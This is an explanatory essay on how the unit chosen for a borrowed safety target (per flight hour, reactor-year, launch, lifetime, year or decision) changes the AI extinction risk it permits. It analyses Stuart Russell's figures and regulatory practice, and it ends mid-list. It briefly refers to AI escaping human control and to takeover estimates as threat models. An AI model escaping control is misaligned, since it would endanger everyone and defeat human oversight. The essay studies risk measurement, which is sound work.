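# The choice of unit when a safety target from another industry is applied to AI extinction risk

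## What a borrowed risk target is and why its unit matters

A risk target is the highest probability or rate of a stated harm that a regulator, or an author writing about safety, treats as tolerable. Aviation authorities have targets for catastrophic aircraft failures per flight hour, nuclear regulators for reactor core damage per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), and chemical regulators for cancers per lifetime among people who take in a substance. Every such target has a unit, or denominator, which in these examples is the flight hour, the reactor-year or the lifetime.

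People who think AI could cause human extinction, typically by escaping human control, have borrowed these numbers to say how small the risk would have to be. But there is no agreed unit for applying them to AI. The same number could be applied per trained model, per company, per hour of operation, per year or per human lifetime, and the amount of risk allowed would be different in each case.

### Russell's argument

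A prominent example of a borrowed risk target comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI. In December 2025, he told the journalist Damian Whitworth in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* that if one in ten million per year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, then the acceptable chance of extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

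Russell gave a longer version the same month on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO. He put the tolerable chance "that the plant is going to have a meltdown" at one in a million per year, with one in ten million for the best plants. Extinction is much worse than a meltdown, so its tolerable chance has to be lower. To set that lower figure, he looked at the background risk from giant asteroids, which he put at roughly one in 500 million to one in a billion per year, and settled on one in 100 million.

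Russell's nuclear figure varies. It is one in a million on the podcast and in Tanit Koch's column *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, but one in ten million in the Whitworth interview and, for European plants, in Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). His extinction figure hardly changes. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, where he again said that humanity would accept something closer to one in 100 million per year, but drew the comparison with asteroids. So he can't be computing the extinction figure from the nuclear one. The nuclear figure works more like a ceiling, in that whatever risk of extinction we tolerate should be lower than the risk of a meltdown at a well-run plant.

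Nuclear engineers usually state the chance of a meltdown per reactor, and Russell himself says "the plant" on the podcast, but his extinction figure of one in 100 million is for the whole world. The world runs somewhat more than 400 power reactors, and if each of 400 has a one-in-ten-million chance of melting down in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about one in 25,000. Russell's extinction figure is ten times stricter than the figure for a single plant, but 4,000 times stricter than the figure for all plants together, which is the proper counterpart of a worldwide number. He may well want a factor of 4,000, or a larger one, but a listener who hears "one in ten million for meltdowns, one in 100 million for extinction" will think he is asking for a factor of ten. He kept the "per year" from nuclear power and a general sense of how strict a careful industry can be,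 but left out the "per plant".

The asteroid comparison doesn't have this problem, because an asteroid of that size threatens the whole world at once and its risk is already stated per world per year. But its estimated rate is less secure. Russell counted about half a dozen extinction-level events in the past, so his rate of one in 500 million years implies a record some three billion years long. The mass extinctions that palaeontologists usually count all fall within the last 540 million years or so. Dividing by that period gives a rate of about one in 100 million years, which is five times higher, though several of those events probably had causes other than asteroids.

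On the podcast, Russell would require AI companies to prove that the yearly risk of extinction or loss of control is below one in 100 million. Koch also reports that he places the burden of proof on the developer before a product is released. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, from September 2026, he describes a barrier that a developer may cross only after showing that its system has the necessary safety properties, as with aeroplanes and medicines. He had already taken this position in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), where he told senators that in every well-regulated industry the provider must show that the product meets set criteria before deployment, though he conceded that nobody yet knew how to write a useful criterion for existential risk.

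So Russell has in mind a limit on worldwide risk, enforced separately on each system or company. If five companies each prove that they pose a risk of one in 100 million per year, the world faces a risk of roughly five in 100 million per year. Russell doesn't say in any of these statements whether the five companies should share the limit of one in 100 million or each have their own.

### What a unit can do to a conclusion

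A complete risk target specifies a harm, a number and a unit. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell asks governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. His own figure of one in 100 million is a stricter demand if the harm is "extinction or loss of control" than if it is extinction alone. Even when the harm is only extinction, the target still needs a unit, and the example of coal shows that the choice of unit can matter.

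Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson, in their book *Risk/Benefit Analysis* (1982), looked at accidental deaths in American coal mining between 1950 and 1970. Per million tons of coal, deaths fell. Per thousand miners, they rose. Both trends were real, and machinery can produce both at once, because it lets fewer people dig more coal. Invented figures show how:

| | Miners | Tons of coal | Deaths | Deaths per million tons | Deaths per thousand miners |
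|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before machinery | 10,000 | 10 million | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After machinery | 4,000 | 12 million | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In the second row, mining is half as dangerous as before when measured by deaths per ton, but one and a half times as dangerous when measured by deaths per miner. A government that needs a certain tonnage each winter has good reason to use deaths per ton, while a miner deciding whether to keep the job should use deaths per miner. More accident data would not settle their disagreement over whether mining has become safer, because they already agree about the accidents.

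AI could easily produce the same pattern. If a developer halved the risk from each hour that a model runs but ran it for ten times as many hours in the same year, the risk per year would be five times as high.

### Adding up repeated exposures

To move from one unit to another one has to add up risk over many exposures. Let p be the probability of disaster in a single exposure, which might be one flight, one reactor-year or one model. The chance of getting through it is 1 − p. If the exposures are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The probability of at least one disaster is what remains:

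P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in ten and three exposures, the chance of avoiding disaster every time is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so P is 27.1%. The shortcut of multiplying n by p gives 30%, which is slightly too high because it counts cases with two disasters twice. Such cases are rare when np is small, so the shortcut is then accurate. With p at one in 1,000 and 20 exposures, the formula gives 1.98% and the shortcut gives 2%. The shortcut fails when np is large. With p at one in ten and 20 exposures, P is about 88%, but np is 2, and a probability can't exceed 1.

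The 2 is the expected number of disasters, meaning the average over many repeats of the whole series, and not a probability, which can't exceed 1. A rate is an expected number of events per unit of time or activity, so it can exceed 1 too. If a constant rate λ applies over a time T, the probability of at least one event is 1 − e^(−λT), so a rate of two per year gives a probability of about 86% within the first year. Extinction can't happen twice, so "two per year" is best read as an average wait of six months from any point at which people are still alive.

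The stretch of time over which one adds up risk is the horizon, and Russell's argument runs into trouble for want of one. He compares his target with percentages from the heads of AI companies. Whitworth lists 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google, and quotes Russell's conclusion that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". At the New Delhi summit, according to Mint, the factor was 10 to 50 million. The larger factor is what one gets by dividing percentages of that size by one in 100 million. But the target is per year, and the percentages have no period attached. They are guesses about whether the thing ever happens. (Amodei's is also a guess about catastrophic harm, which is wider than extinction.)

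If the 10% and the 25% instead build up evenly over 70 years, the yearly risk is about 0.15% and 0.41%. That falls to between 150,000 and 410,000 times the target of one in 100 million, within the range Russell gave Whitworth. Nothing in the interview suggests that he did this calculation. If one believes the percentages, current AI is nowhere near the target on any of these readings, though Russell himself calls the 25% "a seat of the pants guess". But the size of the shortfall changes by a factor of about 60 depending on the period over which the risk is assumed to build up, which nobody stated.

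### Why extinction is an awkward thing to set a target for

Most targets can be checked against an accident record. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find out why, and over the years authorities can compare the number of crashes with what the target allows. Nuclear power has had few accidents to count, so operators rely on analysis. Russell described on The Diary Of A CEO how they model components, redundancy, warning systems and procedures, and credited this work with cutting the meltdown risk, once about one in 10,000 per year, by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

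Extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to investigate it. The record will therefore always be free of extinctions, which makes it weak evidence that the risk is low. If AI carried a 1% chance of extinction every year, humanity would still have a 90% chance of surviving ten years, and its record would then look the same as if the yearly risk had been one in 100 million. Anyone claiming that AI meets a target that small therefore has to rely on analysis of how the systems work. In testimony quoted by PC Gamer, Russell says that a reliable percentage is very hard to come by, partly because nobody understands the systems well enough.

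Extinction also removes the distinction between individual and societal risk, which other industries depend on. Individual risk is the probability that a particular person dies from a hazard, usually in a year. Societal risk is the probability of an accident that kills a given number of people, such as ten or a thousand. At a nuclear plant, the two differ. Suppose a plant has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a meltdown, and a neighbour would die in one meltdown out of a hundred. The neighbour's individual risk is one in 100 million per year, and the risk to someone on another continent is practically zero. Extinction kills everybody, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the probability that it happens.

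A borrowed target for individual risk is therefore not enough on its own. Regulators commonly regard a risk to an individual as negligible if it is below one in a million per year, which is tiny compared with a person's ordinary chance of dying in a given year. If the yearly probability of extinction were one in a million, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 a year in a population of eight billion, all of it due to a one-in-10,000 chance per century that everyone dies.

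Many people conclude that a target should shrink as the number of deaths grows, but how fast it should shrink is a hard question. Suppose a rule tolerates a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 100 people. Keeping expected deaths the same for an event that kills eight billion gives a limit of about one in eight trillion per year. Someone who also counts the generations who would never be born will want a lower limit than that. Russell's step from meltdown to extinction is a much smaller reduction, a factor of ten or a hundred below the single-plant figure, and rests on judgement.

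The choice of unit is separate from the judgment of how severe the harm is. Two people can agree on how bad extinction is and that the number should be one in 100 million, but still allow very different amounts of total risk because one means per model and the other means for the whole world. The effect of the unit is clearest when the number stays fixed and only the unit changes.

### A reference case

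The example here is an industry of five developers, each with four models in service, for a total of 20 models. Every developer replaces every model once a year, so "per model" and "per model per year" mean the same thing. Each model runs all year as 30,000 simultaneous copies, where a copy is one running instance. A human lifetime is 70 years. These figures are invented for illustration. They are not an estimate of the AI industry in 2026 or a forecast of it, and readers can substitute their own.

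An hour of operation is ambiguous once a model runs as many copies. A model-hour is one clock hour in which a model is in service, however many copies are running; a copy-hour is one hour of running by a single copy. One year of the reference case then contains the following:

| Unit | Number in one year |
|---|---|
| World (all AI together) | 1 |
| Developer | 5 |
| Model | 20 |
| Model-hour | 175,200 |
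| Copy-hour | 5,256,000,000 |

Over one lifetime the industry goes through 1,400 models.

Multiplying a target by the matching count gives the expected number of extinction events it permits per year. When that number is small, it is very close to the implied tolerance, which is the yearly probability of human extinction from all AI together that the target allows for a given unit. If a target of one in 100 million applies to the whole world, the implied tolerance is also one in 100 million. If each developer may use the target in full, the implied tolerance is one in 20 million, and if each model may, it is one in five million. Applied per copy-hour, the same number permits an expected rate of about 53 extinction events a year, or about one a week.

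## How aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight and chemical rules chose their units

### Aviation

People often borrow aviation's figure of one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour. It comes from guidance that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes for aircraft manufacturers, currently *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The figure applies to a single catastrophic failure condition, although it can be mistaken for the tolerable chance of a crash in an hour of flying. A failure condition is a state of the airplane caused by one or more faults, such as the loss of all pitch control. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. A large airplane has many such conditions, and the one-in-a-billion limit applies to each separately.

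The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the British aviation authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s, according to the FAA. The authority took the chance of a severe accident to be about one in a million per flight hour. It estimated that roughly a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave one in 10 million per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together. At first it set no figure for a single condition. But adding up every hazard on an airplane to check the total was onerous, so the authority assumed that there were no more than 100 catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion per flight hour.

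The tolerated crash rate was about 1,000 times higher than one in a billion per hour, which is the limit for each catastrophic failure condition. Regulators derived that limit by roughly guessing that system failures cause a tenth of serious accidents and that an airplane has a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions. They didn't cap the number of conditions, so an airplane with 300, all exactly at the limit, would have three times the total risk from system failures that regulators started from. The FAA may also accept a calculated probability up to three times higher than the limit as still "on the order of" one in a billion.

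The FAA also puts the target in words: a catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur during the whole operational life of all airplanes of one type. Whether this wording agrees with the numerical limit depends on the size of the fleet. If a type had 1,000 airplanes that each flew 60,000 hours, a single condition at the limit would occur 0.06 times on average over the fleet's 60 million hours, which fits the wording well enough. A hundred such conditions would cause an average of six crashes. With 5,000 airplanes, these averages would rise to 0.3 and 30. Real airplanes presumably do better because few of their conditions are at the limit, and the FAA insists that its values are not goals or expectations for accident rates.

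The reference is to one type of airplane because the FAA approves one type at a time. It would like such conditions not to occur on any transport airplane, but it can only ask each manufacturer about its own product. Anyone licensing AI systems one by one would face the same mismatch, since they would care about the risk from all systems together but each applicant could only show the risk from its own.

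Averaging over flight hours can also hide a risk confined to one part of the flight. Suppose a fault matters only during landing and has a one-in-100-million chance of causing a crash on each flight. On a ten-hour flight, simple averaging would reduce that to one in a billion per hour, which would meet the target. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to calculate such a risk per flight and divide it by one hour, whatever the flight's actual length. Calculated this way, the risk is ten times the target.

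The choice of hours over flights still matters for other faults. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours because time of exposure "relates best to our lives", and reports that the European regulator plans to apply the same limit of one in a billion per hour to electric air taxis over congested areas. That limit would allow a 15-minute air taxi flight one-fortieth of the risk it allows a ten-hour airliner flight.

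People who borrow the aviation target often overlook two of its features. First, the FAA rules out designs in which a single failure brings down the airplane, almost regardless of how improbable that failure is, and it doesn't accept a probability calculation alone as proof of safety. Second, the severity scale has no category above catastrophic, which begins at two deaths. The limit falls by a factor of 100 at each step, from one in 100,000 per hour for major conditions to one in 10 million for hazardous ones and one in a billion for catastrophic ones. The target is therefore the same for two deaths as for 500, and the scale gives no basis for deciding how much stricter it should be for eight billion.

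### Nuclear power

Nuclear safety goals limit the risk to people who live near a plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two such goals. The first is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that an average person near the plant faces from other accidents. The second is that operating the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the nearby population's risk of fatal cancer. Kadak (2008), in *Safety Goals Risk Informed Decision Making*, explains that "near" means within one mile of the site boundary for the first goal and within ten miles for the second.

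NRC staff converted the percentages into yearly figures using background rates of about five accidental deaths per 10,000 Americans a year and about two cancer deaths per 1,000. A tenth of one percent of those rates is a yearly risk per person of five in 10 million for accidental death and two in a million for cancer death. Both goals are policy rather than regulation, though they have shaped many of the NRC's decisions.

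Because the goals are percentages of a background risk, they don't depend on how many people live near a plant. A plant with 5,000 neighbours and one with 500,000 can both be exactly at the cancer goal, though the second would cause a hundred times as many deaths. Even the goal for "the population" is a limit on the average person's risk.

Checking a plant against these goals requires a long calculation that covers the reactor, the containment building, the weather and the evacuation. The regulator therefore also uses a simpler objective: core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. That frequency is 200 times the yearly limit on a close neighbour's risk of prompt death. The difference allows for the protection that containment and evacuation provide. A plant exactly at the core-damage objective still meets the prompt-death goal if an average close neighbour's chance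 of prompt death in a core-damage accident is no more than one in 200.

Russell's one in a million per year for a meltdown is 100 times stricter than this objective, and his one in ten million is 1,000 times stricter. He may have in mind what the operators of the best plants calculate, but his figures are too strict as a description of what the American regulator has been willing to accept. If each of the world's roughly 400 power reactors just met the objective, core damage would occur about once every 25 years. That isn't far from the actual record, with major accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

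The reactor-year suits an industry in which each reactor needs its own licence and runs for most of the year, although it gives a site with several reactors a separate risk allowance for each. NRC (1998) noted that the health goals are yearly averages, while the risk can be much higher for short periods, such as when operators lower the coolant level in a shut-down reactor for maintenance. If a plant spends 1% of the year, or less than four days, at 50 times its normal risk, its yearly average rises by only about half, so it could still meet the target.

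### Spaceflight

US rules limit the expected number of casualties among the general public to 0.0001 per space launch, according to eCFR's *Safety criteria* as it stood in August 2026. *Public Risk Criteria and Rationale for Commercial Launch and Reentry* (Wilde, 2014) defines a casualty as a death or an injury serious enough to require a night in hospital. A launch with a one-in-10,000 chance of one casualty would exactly reach the limit, as would a launch with a one-in-a-million chance of 100 casualties. The rules also limit the risk to any one member of the public to one in a million per launch, and require operators to take precautions against failures that could hurt many people at once.

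The current rule allows 100 millionths of a casualty per launch. When the National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000) came out, the US Air Force's limit was 30 millionths, and the FAA, which licenses commercial launches, based its own rule on that number. Both agencies applied the limit separately to each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic gas and distant blast waves. A launch could therefore reach 90 in total. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a combined limit of 100, as the Air Force and NASA had done in 2010.

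The combined limit barely changed the total risk allowed, but it changed which launches could pass. The old separate limits had blocked some of the safer launches and allowed some of the more dangerous ones. A rocket with 40 from debris and five from each of the other hazards failed, though its total was only 50, while a rocket with 30 from each hazard passed with a total of 90. Under the combined limit both pass, and an operator may use the whole 100 on debris. This makes sense from the public's point of view, because an injured person has little reason to care which hazard caused the injury.

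The new limit has one significant figure, so an estimate of up to 149 millionths rounds down to one in 10,000 and passes. ACTA, a risk-analysis company, objected that this raised the limit by half. The FAA replied that nobody can estimate launch risk finely enough for the difference to mean anything. The Delta II rocket had failed nine times in 227 launches, and equally valid methods still put its chance of failure on one mission at under 2% to over 4%. The highest passing estimate nevertheless rose from 90 to 149 millionths, or by about two-thirds, though the FAA's argument about precision is a good one.

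Anyone who sets a limit per launch must also decide where a launch ends. Until 2016, a single limit covered both the launch and the return of a reusable vehicle. Each now has its own limit, so a mission that does both is allowed twice as much risk. The FAA reasoned that the two are separate events. It kept a single limit for suborbital flights, which go up and come straight back down, because nothing comes between the two phases. XCOR, a company planning such flights, had pointed out that re-entry follows within about four minutes and is physically inevitable.

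ACTA found that neither limit covers a vehicle that fails its health check in orbit, which will eventually fall to Earth out of control. FAA agreed, but said that the law allows it to license only deliberate re-entries. Both phases can therefore meet their own limits while the mission as a whole creates a risk that neither limit covers.

How much harm the limit permits depends on how many rockets fly. Wilde calculated that 100 millionths per launch or re-entry comes to about one casualty in 50 years for all space operations worldwide, which implies about 200 missions a year at the limit. At 1,000 missions a year, it would be one casualty every ten years, and every launch would still comply. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2020) also gives American test ranges a yearly figure of 0.003 expected casualties, which allows 30 missions at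 the full limit. The FAA's rule has no yearly cap, but the agency said in 2016 that it would review the limit from time to time, based on the number of launches and re-entries, among other things.

The Air Force had raised its limit after more than 5,000 launches under the old one. Those launches are weak evidence for how high the limit should be. If every one of them had posed a total risk of 30 millionths, the expected number of casualties would have been 0.15, and at 100 millionths it would have been 0.5, so no casualties was the likely outcome either way. A comparison with aviation supports the limit better. Accident data from 1984 to 2003 show about one casualty on the ground per million airliner flights, according to Wilde, so a launch at the limit is about as dangerous to people below as 100 airliner flights. There are far fewer launches than flights, and Wilde wanted the total yearly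 risk from spaceflight to stay at about a third of aviation's.

### Chemicals

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measures cancer risk per lifetime. When it decides how far to clean up a contaminated site, it generally accepts an added lifetime risk of between one in 10,000 and one in a million for an exposed person. Spread evenly over 70 years, that is about one in 700,000 to one in 70 million per year.

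The lifetime follows from the way toxicologists estimate the risk. They give a chemical to rats or mice for most of the animals' lives, or study workers over decades, and from the results they work out how much the chance of cancer rises with each unit of daily dose. For a person they then calculate:

lifetime risk = risk per unit of daily dose × daily dose averaged over a lifetime

Someone who drinks from a contaminated well for seven years and then moves away gets a tenth of the lifetime average dose of someone who drinks from it for 70 years and, by this method, has a tenth of the risk. The calculation doesn't include a probability for any particular year, which would be of little use because a tumour can appear decades after the exposure that caused it. The method assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, which may be wrong at low doses.

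Like the nuclear goals, EPA's range applies to a person and doesn't limit the number of victims. A lifetime risk of one in a million for each of 300 million people would cause about 300 cancers over their lifetimes, or about four a year. The same risk for ten people around a disused factory would almost certainly cause none. EPA dealt with this in its 1989 rule on benzene emissions by using both ends of the range. The most exposed person should face a risk of no more than about one in 10,000, and as many people as possible should be below one in a million.

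The phrase "per lifetime" leaves out another unit, the source of the risk. At a contaminated site, EPA adds up the risks from the different chemicals present, but it doesn't add up the risks from all the sites, foods and products a person encounters in 70 years. The range therefore limits the lifetime risk from a given source, and a person can be exposed to many sources.

### Electronic safety systems

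IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as an automatic shutdown in a chemical plant. It is unusual in having two units and a rule for choosing between them. The rule depends on how often the safety function has to act. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. If there is no more than one demand a year, designers state the average probability that the function fails when needed. If demands are more frequent, or the function works continuously, they state the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The standard has four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest:

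| Level | Up to one demand a year: probability of failure per demand | More frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

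The two columns agree when a shutdown system faces one demand a year. A system that fails on one demand in 10,000 will then fail to act about once in 10,000 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so that is roughly once in 100 million hours, the figure in the other column.

If the same system faced 100 demands a year, it would fail to act once a century. Its failure rate would still be one in 10,000 demands, but it would fail more often than a rarely used system with the same rate. A rate per hour reflects this difference. It also works for functions such as controlling a motor's speed, where there are no separate demands to count.

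### Starr's fatalities per hour

The targets above come from regulators and engineers who each worked within one field. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, looked for a pattern in the risks of activities as different as skiing, air travel and electric power. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he assumed that the risks people had tolerated in the past show what level they find acceptable. He needed a common unit to compare the activities and chose deaths per hour of exposure, because he thought an hour was closer than a year to how people decide whether to do something. He reported that using years gave much the same results.

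Starr concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as living with power stations. He also found that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

The choice of unit could produce or remove the thousandfold gap that people remember. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sport kills one participant per 25,000 hours, and that an industrial hazard kills at a thousandth of that rate. Participants do the sport for 25 hours a year, so their yearly risk is one in 1,000. Neighbours of the industrial site are exposed for all 8,760 hours of the year, so their yearly risk is about one in 2,900. The sport is therefore 1,000 times as dangerous per hour but only about three times as dangerous per year. Starr says that his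 own results held when the unit changed, but anyone who reuses his factor of 1,000 with another unit would have to check that again.

In 1975, Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and found that his conclusions depended heavily on assumptions and on how the numbers were handled. With different but reasonable choices, the third-power relationship no longer held. A more basic objection to Starr's method is that people may have put up with a risk because they didn't know about it or had no say.

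### The activity behind the numbers

Each of these units works as long as the amount of activity stays close to what the regulators expected. Aviation regulators had an idea of how many hours a type of airplane would fly. Reactors take years to build, so nuclear regulators can anticipate growth in their number. Chemical rules use a human lifetime, which hardly changes. The number of launches is the least predictable of the four quantities, and the launch regulator expressly promised to revisit its risk limit if that number changed. The amount of AI activity is even less predictable, because a developer with enough computing power can double the number of running copies of a model without building anything new.

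The calculations also assume that failures are mostly independent. Engineers usually show that a catastrophic condition is extremely improbable by multiplying the probabilities of several separate faults. The FAA warns that these faults may not be independent in practice, and it asks manufacturers to look for fires, leaks, maintenance errors and design mistakes that could disable several systems at once. Analysts at the American launch ranges treat launches as independent trials with the same probability of failure, though the FAA acknowledges that no two launches are exactly alike.

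Sometimes the assumption fails badly. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes within five months had killed 346 people. The same flight-control software had contributed to both crashes, and every airplane of that type carried it. The crashes showed that the safety analysis had been wrong, and the rest of the fleet stayed grounded until Boeing had changed the software. Society could absorb the loss and correct the mistake. The same is true of a meltdown or a rocket that falls on a town, which is part of why regulators could start from rough guesses, such as 100 failure conditions, and keep them for half a century. The FAA defends its old numbers mainly by arguing that airplanes designed under them have proved acceptably safe in service. An extinction target could never be defended that way, so whoever sets one would need to get the volume of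 activity and the shared faults right in advance.

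## Per year, over a lifetime or for a single decision

Time is the easiest unit to convert, because a year has the same length in every industry. The strict end of EPA's range for cancer risk is one in a million per lifetime, which at a constant rate is about 1.4 in 100 million per year. That is about 1.4 times Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year. Without the conversion, EPA's limit would look a hundred times laxer than Russell's.

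In the other direction, a yearly risk of one in 10,000 comes to 0.7% over 70 years and 9.5% over 1,000 years.

| Constant yearly risk | Over 70 years | Over 1,000 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00007% | 0.001% | 100 million years |
| 1 in a million | 0.007% | 0.1% | 1 million years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 9.5% | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.8% | 63% | 1,000 years |

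If Russell's one in 100 million applied to all AI over a 70-year lifetime instead of a single year, the implied tolerance would drop to one in seven billion per year.

A lifetime is a natural period for cancer because a person's risk of cancer ends at death. Humanity has no fixed lifespan, so "one in a million per lifetime" could mean two things. It could limit the total risk over the next 70 years and set no limit after that. Or the same limit could apply to each generation in turn, which amounts to a permanent yearly limit of 1.4 in 100 million.

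A yearly limit that never expires permits near-certain extinction in the end. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that at a constant yearly rate, extinction is eventually certain and the expected wait, in years, is one divided by that rate. At one in 10,000 per year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years. At Russell's one in 100 million, it would have an even chance of lasting 69 million years, but the chance of extinction would be 99.995% over the billion years or so before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

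I doubt many people would reject Russell's limit because of what it permits over 69 million years. The objection is much more serious for a limit of one in 10,000, because the 9.5% risk builds up over about 1,000 years.

The risk doesn't build up to certainty if the yearly rate falls fast enough. If the rate starts at one in 10,000 and halves every century, the total risk over all future time is only about 1.4%. A slower decline may not be enough. If the rate halves only each time the number of years doubles, as from year 100 to year 200 and then to year 400, the yearly risks still add up without limit.

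*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that people should refuse all extinction risks from now on. Its reasoning is that anyone who accepts such a risk once, for some benefit, can be persuaded to accept another later, and the risks add up until extinction is nearly certain. Putting off refusal only invites further postponement. The post compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round, where the chance of surviving every round is about one in 83 million.

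That is right if the risks are equal and never end. But someone could accept a 1% risk today and insist that each later risk be at most a tenth of the one before, and the total would never exceed about 1.1%. So the argument supports a limit on the total, which needn't be zero. Separately, a commenter on the post objected that succeeding with advanced AI might not be one more draw from the urn, since a safe and very capable AI could protect humanity from all later draws. If so, a constant yearly rate is the wrong model.

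### When the risk comes all at once

Suppose that all the risk lies in one transition, from AI that people can control to AI far more capable than they are, and that this transition has a 1% chance of causing extinction. Averaged over ten years, the risk is one in 1,000 per year, and over 70 years it is one in 7,000 per year. Averaged over a million years, it is one in 100 million per year, which meets Russell's target. A yearly average with no stated period allows that last calculation, even though nobody would defend it.

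The FAA faced a smaller version of this problem with faults that matter only during landing, and solved it by assigning the whole risk to a single hour. For AI, one could assign the whole 1% to the year of the transition. The limit would then have to hold in every year, not just on average.

When nobody knows when the AI transition will come, a one-off risk can look like a steady one. If the transition carries a 1% chance of extinction and is equally likely to fall in any of the next 20 years, the risk as seen from today is 0.05% in each year. The difference still matters for decisions. Stopping after ten years would avoid half of a steady risk, but by then a one-off risk may already be over or may still lie entirely ahead. Postponing the transition by a year also cuts this year's risk to zero, which makes a yearly limit easier to meet, but the chance of extinction from going ahead is still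 1% unless someone uses the extra year to make the AI safer.

A limit on the decision itself avoids these problems. It would bar anyone from going ahead with the transition unless the chance of its causing extinction is below some figure, whatever the date. But someone must then define what counts as one decision. A developer might train a system, test it inside the company, release it to a few customers and then release it to everyone. If each step counts as a separate decision with its own allowance, the developer gets four allowances for what is really one gamble. The American launch rules have a mild form of this problem, because they set separate limits for launch and re-entry.

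Published estimates of AI risk come in several of these units. In 2023 Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for reference classes, which are groups of comparable past events whose frequency can serve as a first guess. For the chance that an AI more capable than people causes extinction, he made three kinds of estimate: for the first ten years, for the first 50, and per event, meaning the chance that the AI, once invented, ever does so. He used all three because some risks are easier to think about by the year and others by the event. What ultimately matters, he thought, is whether the catastrophe ever happens, but the timing affects what people can do about it. Some of his averages were:

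| Reference class | Ten years | Fifty years | Per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0.0011% | 0.0054% | 0.12% |
| Arrival of a much more intelligent or capable species | 1.6% | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| AI incident that kills everyone, judged from incidents so far | 0.014% | 0.072% | 0.0001% |
| Serious defect in a product | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

For the known threats, the 50-year figure is five times the ten-year figure, as expected at a constant rate. The figure per event is 23 times higher than the 50-year figure because it applies once the threat, such as a large asteroid, has arrived. For AI incidents, the figure per event is far lower than the ten-year figure because the event is the invention of one AI system, and a great many are invented in a decade. Product defects have the same figure in every column because Freitas-Groff had no way to spread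 them over time. For the arrival of a new species, he lengthened the periods beyond ten and 50 calendar years to allow for how much faster he expected an AI to act.

These figures are rough, as he said himself, and his overall range for extinction by 2070 ran from one in 10,000 to one in six. Using the first row, someone who compares the per-event estimate with a per-decade limit will wrongly conclude that the danger is more than 100 times too high, even if both come from the same view of the world.

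### What economists' models do with a one-off risk

Economists who model AI extinction also have to choose between these units. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, treats the risk as a single event at the end of a dangerous period. In his baseline, the period lasts ten years and the event has a 1% chance of killing everyone. He varies the period between five and 20 years, so converting the 1% to a yearly rate would give anything from 0.2% to 0.05%, even though the total risk is the same.

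Jones does need to count in years when he converts the risk into money. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's economic output per person, about $85,000, so his argument would seem to call for spending the entire economy's output if the sum were due in one year. Because the $100,000 is a one-time sum, it can be spread over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives, which could justify spending roughly 5% to 10% of income every year.

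Growiec and Prettner allow for a delay. They imagine a planner who chooses on behalf of humanity between slow growth with no AI risk and much faster growth with some chance of extinction. In one of their cases the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year, is moderately averse to risk and expects AI to raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. This planner would accept:

- a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction (the text of the paper has 0.0028%, but its table gives 0.0028, which is 0.28%);
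- a 1.24% chance of extinction 50 years later, on top of a tiny immediate risk;
- a risk that builds up towards a steady rate of no more than about 0.009% per year.

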